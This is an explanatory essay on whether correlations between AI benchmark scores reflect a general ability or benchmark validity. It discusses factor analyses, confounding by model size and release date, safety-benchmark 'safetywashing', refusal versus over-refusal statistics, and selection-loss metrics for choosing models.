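Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Factor analysis looks for a common factor like this in a table of correlations. It gives each test a loading, the correlation between the test and the unobserved factor. If one factor is the only thing two tests share, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings.

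*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports correlations that illustrate this. The table below uses four of its twelve tests. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, "advanced maths" covers statistics, algebra and econometrics, and the history test requires reading long passages. The loadings that best reproduce the six correlations between these tests are about 0.76 for HellaSwag, 0.80 for GSM8K, 0.89 for advanced maths and 0.92 for history.

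| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| HellaSwag and advanced maths | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag and European history | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K and advanced maths | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K and European history | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Advanced maths and European history | 0.80 | 0.82 |

One factor reproduces the table fairly well, accounting for 72% of the variation in the four tests (the average of the squared loadings). But the two mathematics tests agree with each other more than the factor predicts, as do the two tests that depend on reading, which is some sign of narrower abilities.

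Ilić and Gignac found a mean Pearson correlation of 0.73 among all twelve tests across 591 models, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Among people, the mean correlation between mental tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50. Part of that gap comes from greater noise in the human tests. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of tests in a standard human battery at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, compared with a median of 0.97 for the models' tests. Correcting for reliability would raise the human correlation to about 0.6 and leave the models' correlation near 0.75.

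The tests were also rather alike, since nine of the twelve came from MMLU and had the same multiple-choice format. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, which covers 32 models and 89 benchmarks, finds that correlations between benchmarks are consistently high and depend strongly on features such as question format. A model that is good at picking from four options will score higher on every test that uses this format, whatever the subject.

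More recent benchmark collections also have a dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Such a factor summarizes the correlations but doesn't reveal what caused them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on their general factor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62, so size is an obvious candidate for the cause.

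### Removing the effect of model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning tasks. The mean Spearman correlation between pairs of parts was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up attributes in a list.

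Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each task score from a model's number of parameters. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction, so it is positive if a model did better than expected for its size. The mean correlation between residuals on different tasks was 0.48.

The formula for a partial correlation shows how a shared cause can produce such a drop. If tests x and y both correlate with size z, the correlation that remains after removing a straight-line effect of size is

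r after removing z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If size accounted for 31% of the variation in each of two tests, controlling for it would lower a correlation of 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.48. In Kearns's data, size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation, depending on the task, so the observed drop is about as large as expected.

Kearns also found a factor that accounts for 72% of the common variance, the variation that the tests share. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor, and most of the original correlation remained after adjusting for size, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than Kearns's description of the factor as a proxy for size. The factor disappeared in Kearns's preferred analysis, which included size and used a transformation to straighten the curved relation between ability and scores. But it also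 disappeared with the transformation alone, so the transformation must be responsible.

The remaining 0.48 may not reflect general ability either. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and both differences could affect performance on every task.

### Release date and the first factor

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied release date instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The company tests every model the same way, which removes one source of inconsistency. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

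Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with software tools. In GDPval, for example, judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and in τ³-Banking, agents carry out banking procedures. The other eight cover science, knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the four "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the rest don't.

All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with random numbers in a table of the same shape. The strongest factor in the real data accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second accounted for only 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57. By this rule, which Zhu had chosen in advance, there was only one factor, so the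 economic benchmarks didn't form a separate one.

In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. A curve based on release date alone explained about half the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the linear time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall.

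| Models in the analysis | Fall in the first factor's share |
|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 14.9 points |
| 89 models, one configuration each | 24.1 points |
| 58 with known training compute | 16.5 points |
| The same 58, adjusting for compute as well as date | 9.3 points |

Zhu predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reports that the main analysis missed this target, with a fall of 14.9. The miss hardly matters, because the difference is practically zero and Zhu based the target on a misreading of Kearns's results. The width of the interval is a more serious problem. Release date is clearly correlated with the first factor, but we can't tell from this study how much of the factor would remain without it.

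When Zhu kept three factors after the date adjustment, against the rule, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. This may hint at a separate ability for practical work. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" may be the wrong name for it.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

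Zhu's second, more practical test measures how well a model's scores on eleven benchmarks predict its score on the twelfth. If a single average predicts that score as well as several factors do, there is little reason to keep track of separate abilities.

For GDPval, the procedure works as follows:

1. Remove the GDPval scores and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Use four of the groups to calculate three factors from the other eleven benchmarks.
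3. In the same four groups, fit one formula that predicts GDPval from a model's average score and another that predicts it from the three factors.
4. Apply both formulas to the fifth group and compare the predictions with the real GDPval scores.
5. Repeat until every group has been the fifth group once.

Calculating the factors without the fifth group matters, because otherwise its models would influence the factors that later predict their own scores.

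On the four economic benchmarks, the single average explained a mean of 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. The factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where guessing the average score for every model would give an error of about 1, so they contain some extra information. But they improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks slightly more, so the gain isn't evidence that economic benchmarks are special.

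These results come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor score is above a certain value. The three factors made those methods' predictions much worse, raising the error by 0.23 and 0.18.

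The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single average, and 96 configurations is a small sample for methods that repeatedly split the data. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the extra factors, but it does show that their advantage is small enough to depend on the choice of method.

The test was also less strict than removing all four economic benchmarks at once, as Zhu acknowledges. When Zhu removed one, the other three stayed in, and Terminal-Bench Hard helped to predict another version of Terminal-Bench. Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation. An average that predicts a new benchmark well across these models may do so in large part because it separates newer and larger models from older and smaller ones.

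### High correlations and current models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that models, unlike the people who take intelligence tests, are designed to improve on their predecessors. Later models are therefore better than early ones at everything, so two tests can correlate highly even if they measure unrelated abilities.

Suppose scores on two tests both rise by 15 points a year. Among models released on the same day, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 8 points and are independent of scores on the other. If releases are spread evenly over time, the expected Pearson correlation depends only on the length of the period compared.

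| Period covered | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Four years | 0.82 |
| One year | 0.23 |
| Three months | 0.02 |

These two tests would agree strongly when compared across four years of models, but that agreement would not help an insurer choose among models from the last three months.

Real benchmarks have more in common than these two tests. If release date affected Zhu's benchmarks only through a general factor, removing its effect would lower their mean correlation from 0.79 to roughly 0.66. Models released together still range from small, cheap ones to flagships. Among contemporary models with only 30% of that spread, range restriction would reduce the correlation further, to about 0.25, and two benchmarks would order only about 58% of model pairs the same way.

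*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives an example with 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. Their scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with their scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA. On the fitted line, a 1.3-point difference in coding corresponds to only 0.7 points in science. The 95% prediction interval is about 16 points either way, so a buyer who wanted the best of the five for science would need a science test.

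Krakauer compared the correlations between MMLU, GSM8K, a harder mathematics test called MATH and the coding test HumanEval in separate periods. The mean correlation was 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialise. That is possible, but a single correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. Saturation could also have lowered the figure, because the best models had little room left to differ on the older tests.

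Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window. A benchmark maker could easily report one correlation for all models and another for those released in the past six months. The second would have a wider interval but be more relevant to most buyers.

### Isn't the shared trend real progress?

Newer models are better at many things, so subtracting the effect of release date may remove what the benchmarks should measure. Zhu agrees that the trend shared by all the benchmarks includes real improvement and doesn't treat it as noise. Adjusting for date helps show what a benchmark adds to the knowledge that a model is new, but the adjusted scores aren't better measurements of ability.

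Some decisions depend on the trend. If an insurer still uses a model from 2023 and wants to know whether a current one would write better letters, improvement on dozens of different benchmarks is fair evidence that it would. But the insurer can't use the trend to choose between two models released in the same month.

How far benchmark progress extends to untested work depends on what causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

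In the deep world, a model with a better general score should write better letters for the insurer, even if no developer has ever thought about insurance. In the contingent world, it would do so only if developers had also worked on something similar. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark whose questions haven't leaked, but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

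Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. In its data, one dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. The top five models on this second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents and suggests that work on one ability doesn't automatically improve the others. The second dimension may partly reflect how Epoch AI filled in missing scores, since few models had scores on every benchmark.

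### Agent benchmarks agree less consistently

Agents have to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, so their rankings might depend more on the task. Patel and colleagues report that Exgentic (2026), a study of agents by Bandel and colleagues, found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. With normally distributed data, two benchmarks with correlations in this range would order about 61% to 83% of pairs of agents the same way. Bandel and colleagues conclude that current agent designs suit particular kinds of tasks and don't generalise robustly.

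Some of that range could be noise. Six benchmarks make 15 pairs. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.73 and the comparison covered ten agents, the lowest and highest of the 15 observed correlations would typically be around 0.2 and 0.9.

*AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills that agents need, also agrees only moderately with ordinary benchmarks. Its Spearman correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images in many subjects, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, which tests chart reading. The comparisons used only 150 to 250 questions from each of the other benchmarks. With 150 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, enough to reorder close competitors. Agent tests can agree closely when their tasks are alike. One part of *AgentVQA*, on spatial planning, correlated at 0.895 with an interactive test of similar skills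 across 12 models, with an interval from about 0.59 to 0.98.

In Zhu's results, the four economic benchmarks, which all involve practical or agent-like work, correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Agent tasks therefore don't always rank models differently from academic tests. However, Artificial Analysis tests every model under the same conditions, while an agent's results elsewhere may also depend on the framework around the model, as they did in the trading tests. If so, a company that builds its own agent can't rely on the high agreement between benchmarks of bare models.

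## What does a low correlation say about a benchmark's validity?

A low correlation may mean that a benchmark is bad, but it can also come from noise, a poor reference, an unlucky choice of models, or two good tests measuring different things. Benchmarks mostly agree with one another, so a low correlation stands out, and people tend to blame the benchmark. Suppose a leaderboard's correlation with success at the insurer's letters is only 0.2. The insurer shouldn't choose a model by that leaderboard alone, but it can't yet tell whether the leaderboard is flawed.

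### Possible causes and how to check them

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Repeat each evaluation with new questions or votes and see whether it agrees with itself |
| Models too similar | Add weaker and stronger models and see whether the correlation rises |
| Curved or reversed relation | Plot the models, and make sure a high score is good on both evaluations |
| Different abilities, measured on purpose | See whether each test agrees with other tests of its own ability |
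| Different formats | Ask the same questions in both formats |
| Flawed benchmark | Read the questions, the models' answers and the marking |
| Flawed reference | Do the same for the reference, for example by having experts judge a sample of the votes again |

Noise and a narrow range of models are worth checking first, because either can lower the correlation between two perfectly valid tests.

Switching from Pearson's correlation to Spearman's doesn't help if the relation changes direction. Suppose a test measures how much detail models put in their letters, and customers like some detail but not too much. Five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for detail and 40, 60, 70, 60 and 40 for customer satisfaction. Both correlations are 0, although the detail score predicts satisfaction perfectly.

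A low correlation can have several causes at once. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, another test of judges. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.51. The judges' scores spanned 60.4 points on JudgeBench but only 13.5 on MT-Bench, where neighbours were less than a point apart on average, so small errors could change the ranking there. The tests also differ in purpose, since the MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred and the JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct. Resampling the questions would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

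### Which of the two tests is at fault?

A correlation is symmetrical, so it can't show which of two tests is the bad one. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the ability the insurer cares about, and the reference correlates with that ability at only 0.3. If the two tests have nothing else in common, their expected correlation is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It would also be 0.27 if the reference correlated with the ability at 0.9 and the benchmark at 0.3.

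Researchers who validate health questionnaires have the same problem. Abma, Rovers and van der Wees (2016), in *Appraising convergent validity of patient-reported outcome measures in systematic reviews*, point out that when two questionnaires are used to validate each other and don't correlate as predicted, the result doesn't show which one is at fault. The new questionnaire may not measure what it should, or the older one may not. Both may also be sound, and the theory that they should correlate may be wrong.

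Studies of AI models often blame a low correlation on one of the two measures being compared. Chi and colleagues, in Copilot Arena, and Yu and colleagues, in LiveTradeBench, both blamed the static benchmarks. They may be right, but the correlations would also have been low if the user votes in Copilot Arena or the trading returns in LiveTradeBench had ranked the models badly.

A third test can help. If it correlates at 0.8 with the ability in the example above, it should correlate at 0.72 with the good test and 0.24 with the poor one. This only works if the third test doesn't share a flaw with either of them.

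A reliable reference is not necessarily valid, either. Two of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95. The researchers also showed them every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position equally often. Instead, one position won about 63% of the time with Gemini and 69% with Qwen.

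*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports that a panel of 43 experts found no true gold standard for health questionnaires, except that the full version of a questionnaire can serve as the standard for a shortened one. The same exception makes sense for AI benchmarks. If scores on a 100-question version of MMLU correlate poorly with scores on the full test, the short version is a poor substitute, whatever MMLU itself measures.

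A low correlation may also mean that the reference measure was a poor choice. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*, a review of questionnaires about how doctors and patients reach decisions together, found that more than half of the instruments tested for predicted correlations did not show them. The reviewers suspected that researchers had chosen unsuitable comparisons, partly because the field had no agreed definition of shared decision making. AI researchers don't have an agreed definition of "reasoning" either, so tests of reasoning benchmarks could have the same problem.

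### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues dealt with the lack of a trusted reference by comparing groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters where the size is public, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and computed the Spearman correlation across the models for every pair of benchmarks. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should correlate strongly, and more strongly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

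They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the scale. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results. This second check is rough, because a random ranking of three models would match HELM's one time in six. But reading the answers confirmed that something was wrong. On bAbI, a set of short puzzles, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word route such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. Someone who saw only the low correlation might have blamed the models' reasoning or the puzzles instead of the instructions.

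Among the 48 benchmarks that remained, the mean correlation between tests of the same capability was 0.29 higher than between tests of the same safety concept. For refusal, bias and unsafe text detection, the correlations were often near zero or negative. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias may therefore rank models in unrelated or opposite orders.

Excluding summarization, tests of different capabilities agreed as strongly on average as tests of the same capability, so the model ranking from a reasoning benchmark was about as similar to one from a knowledge benchmark as to one from another reasoning benchmark. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these capability tests have convergent validity but lack discriminant validity.

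Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks whose answers are either right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, one with a single ability for each AI model and another with a separate ability for each AI model on each benchmark. They compared how well the two predicted answers left out of the fitting, using AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one.

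| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two tests of the same safety concept | 0.032 |

Desai and colleagues found that treating abilities as separate helped no more for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same, because the researchers did not remove the general factor. Differences between the two might appear once it is removed.

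Old, weak models alone do not explain the results. With the models split at October 2024, the gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was 0.21 for the older half and 0.38 for the newer half.

### Safety tests that follow general ability

Some safety benchmarks in the study agreed more with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. Ren, Basart and colleagues had examined this problem two years earlier in *Safetywashing* (2024), using 26 chat models. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for general ability, adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer, and correlated each safety benchmark with the general ability score.

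| Safety test | Safe behaviour or quality | Spearman correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and present the gain as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

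A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with ability. An insurer, for example, wants accurate letters whether the accuracy comes from special training or greater general knowledge. The correlation matters when someone claims that a score reflects safety work in particular.

Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a safety test is good. A test with random scores would have a low correlation too. A low correlation estimated from only 26 models is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from about −0.12 to 0.61, so its true correlation could be close to 0.675, the average correlation between capability benchmarks in their data.

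WMDP shows a strong but reversed relation. It tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and more capable models know more of the answers. Refusals are a newer complication. In Desai and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so a model that knows the answers can still score poorly. If the most capable models refuse most often, the correlation will move towards zero even though their knowledge keeps growing.

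### Does format matter more than concept?

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a format. They took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and sorted them into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program checks against a reference, and free answers that a language model judges. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

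These figures probably overstate the effect of format. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so the AI-judged benchmarks and the refusal benchmarks are almost the same group. The second regression would give a similar result even if format had no effect, as long as refusal were a separate trait and reasoning and comprehension were hard to tell apart.

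The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark. This part ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests did, and its correlation with each of two reasoning tests was about 0.5. But choosing between two written options is a different task from refusing a request, as well as a different format, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of format.

The bias benchmarks allow a better comparison because several of them score race and gender separately. If they measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct concepts, one benchmark's race score should agree more with another benchmark's race score than with its own gender score. Instead, correlations between scores for different groups within one benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks' scores for the same group. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the correlations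 between benchmarks can't have averaged more than 0.28. A company that wants to know which model treats women fairly would get very different answers depending on the benchmark.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the form of the questions. Ren and colleagues used two rules to score the confidence that the same chat models expressed in the same MMLU answers. Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Calibration error, which measures whether answers given with, for example, 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it mostly tracks accuracy across different models.

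Two benchmarks often differ in both format and content. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches existing benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use. For knowledge of the Hindu religion, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test came nearly last on related text-continuation items from HellaSwag. The low agreement could come from the format or from the different facts in the questions. To find out which, a researcher would have to put the same facts into both formats.

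### BBQ: a bias test that goes with reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the information is missing. Other BBQ questions do include the information needed to answer them.

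Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

Desai and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous questions require reasoning, but they averaged accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the questions that have a clear answer. In Ren and colleagues' data, scores on the clear questions correlated at 0.77 with general ability, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated at −0.37. Ordinary reading comprehension may therefore account for much of the link with reasoning that Desai and colleagues found. However, Ren and colleagues tested older models, and the interval around −0.37 just includes zero. An easy check would be to correlate each set separately with the reasoning tests, using the newer models.

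Bias tests also agree so poorly with each other that BBQ accuracy can easily correlate more with reasoning than with other bias tests. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends partly on reasoning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't measure bias at all.

Still, the label matters because an insurer that has to treat all claimants equally could mistake an improvement in reading for an improvement in fairness. BBQ accuracy was the only bias test in the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

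### Refusal and over-refusal: a negative correlation that makes sense

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Higher scores are better on both. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score and the worst possible over-refusal score, so a negative correlation between the two would not be surprising. Desai and colleagues found a mean correlation of −0.42.

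Whether the correlation should be negative depends on how the models differ. Suppose they vary in caution, meaning how readily they refuse anything, and in discernment, meaning how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Caution raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score, while discernment raises both. If the two traits are independent and affect the scores equally strongly, then, leaving noise aside,

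r = (variance in discernment − variance in caution) / (variance in discernment + variance in caution)

A correlation of −0.42 would mean that caution varies about 2.4 times as much as discernment. If every developer chose the same level of caution, the two tests would correlate positively. The mean correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones, so caution may now account for less of the difference between models.

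The judges could also have produced some of the negative correlation. An AI judge that mistakes hesitant answers for refusals would give a hesitant model too high a score for refusal and too low a score for over-refusal. When Desai and colleagues replaced the judge on four of the benchmarks, the correlation changed only from −0.42 to −0.48, so it doesn't depend on one judge's errors, though both judges could make the same mistake.

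The analysis of individual answers also suggests that refusal and over-refusal are different. Modeling a separate ability for each test improved AUC by 0.062 when one test measured refusal and the other over-refusal, but by only 0.021 when both measured refusal. Part of that difference is expected by design, because a statistical model with a single ability can't represent a negative relation between two tests.

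### Concepts made of several parts

Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety tests may come from the nature of safety as a concept rather than from poor measurement. They compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another for the total to be useful.

Mokkink and colleagues use a questionnaire about stress to explain the difference. Losing a job, getting divorced and having a death in the family can all contribute to stress, but there is no reason to expect people who experience one to experience the others, so low correlations between the questions are not a defect. In a questionnaire about anxiety symptoms, by contrast, a single underlying state should affect all the answers. Mokkink and colleagues suggest asking whether we would expect every score to change if the concept changed.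 If not, the concept is probably a collection of parts.

Bias in AI models may be such a collection. Training a model not to assume that men are stronger doesn't necessarily change how it predicts people's incomes from their race and education. The quality of the insurer's letters is another example, since a letter can have the right amount but a rude tone.

This defence limits what a developer can claim from a good BBQ score. If bias consists of largely unrelated parts, the score covers only one of them and doesn't show that a model is unbiased in general. The defence is also too convenient if researchers think of it only after seeing a low correlation.

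### When high and low agreement both count as success

Benchmark makers can count either high or low agreement with other benchmarks in their favor. Perlitz and colleagues note that papers often cite high agreement with established benchmarks as proof that a new one is valid. Makers who want to measure something new cite low agreement as proof that they have succeeded. Perlitz and colleagues list Holmes, which tests linguistic knowledge, and ProbeLM, which tests judgments of plausibility, as examples of the second approach.

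Each argument can be reasonable, but not if the makers choose between them after seeing the correlation. Suppose they predict a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with other tests of the same ability. If a valid benchmark would produce such a result 60% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time, seeing it triples the odds that the benchmark is valid. If the makers would have accepted any correlation as support, they would have found support whether or not the benchmark was valid, so the odds stay the same. A high or low correlation should therefore count as evidence of validity only if someone stated the expected direction and size beforehand.

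The prediction must also be one that could easily have failed. Perlitz and colleagues mention a new benchmark whose makers checked it against AlpacaEval with six models in three sizes. With such a spread of sizes, a positive correlation was likely even if the new benchmark measured something else. Abma and colleagues point out that predictions of weak correlations between loosely related concepts also usually come true, and recommend using them only to check that related concepts correlate more strongly. Benchmark makers who claim novelty should first show that their scores are reliable, then predict at least one strong correlation with a relevant measure as well as the weak ones.

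Health researchers routinely predict how strongly measures should correlate before testing a questionnaire. *Cultural adaptation and preliminary psychometric assessment of the IMEVID questionnaire*, a study of adults with diabetes in Peru, predicted moderate correlations between emotional wellbeing and both diet and treatment habits, and weak ones between unrelated topics such as tobacco use and information about diabetes. A weak correlation between emotional wellbeing and diet would have counted against the questionnaire, as would a strong one between tobacco use and diabetes information.

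AI researchers can also state their predictions before running a test. Norman and colleagues listed seven before they tested the newest judges, and some failed. They expected three reasoning models to have a position bias below 0.05, but only one did. They also expected the judges' scores on MT-Bench to span no more than 5 points, but the scores spanned 13.5. Because the predictions were numerical, readers can see which ones were wrong.

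Desai and colleagues test two predictions. The first, that BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning, came from earlier research on other data, so the test is fair. The second is that DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict people's incomes, correlates more with knowledge tests than with bias tests. They report a difference of 0.14, but they got the idea from the same table of correlations they used to test it. With 48 benchmarks in the table, some were bound to look mislabelled by chance, so the reported p-value of 0.002 is too low. The idea is plausible because a model that knows more about real income gaps may reproduce them in its predictions and score worse on fairness. A proper test would need models that weren't in the original table.

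Benchmark makers who don't know enough about AI abilities to predict an exact correlation in advance can still predict a range. Abma and colleagues admit that such predictions are partly educated guesses and that another team might make different ones, so they used wide, overlapping bands, such as 0.3 to 0.7 for a moderate correlation and above 0.7 for a high one. Benchmark makers who can't predict even a range that wide don't yet know what their benchmark should agree with, so they can't use the correlation to judge whether the benchmark is valid.

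## How can a claim of transfer be tested better than with one correlation?

An insurer choosing a model to draft its letters needs to know whether the top model on a static benchmark is also the best at letters and, if not, how much worse it is than the best one. A correlation doesn't show either, but the insurer can easily work out both from the scores used to compute it.

### Measures of a good choice

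Top-choice agreement means that the benchmark's leader also performs best live. Over many decisions, it is the percentage of decisions where this is true. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the two evaluations put in the same order. Selection loss is the best live score minus the live score of the benchmark's leader.

Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture than a correlation. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of new ventures had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with their actual success and ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) call the same measure "decision accuracy" in *DataDecide*. They trained small models on 25 collections of text to find out which would produce the best larger model. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs of collections in the same order as the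 ranking from models with a billion.

Example B has six models with static scores of 20, 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 and respective live scores of 10, 64, 62, 65, 61 and 63. The model with the highest static score scores 63 live, and the best live score is 65. The table compares this case with a version of Example A in which the two best models swap their static scores.

| | Example B | Example A with the top two swapped |
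|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Top-choice agreement | No | No |
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| Selection loss | 2 points | 45 points |

In the second case, the benchmark orders only one of 15 pairs wrongly, but that mistake means losing half of the best model's 90 live points. In Example B, it orders six pairs wrongly, but those mistakes hardly matter.

A small loss doesn't prove that the benchmark helped. In Example B, picking at random from the five good models would also lose 2 points on average. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) therefore measures recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a selection method achieves. In Example B, recovery is 82% across all six models and zero across the five good ones.

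Landesberg applied this to an AI judge that picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 requests. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from some requests getting better answers than others, which doesn't help the judge choose among answers to the same request. Including both old and new models in a comparison can inflate a benchmark's correlation in a similar way.

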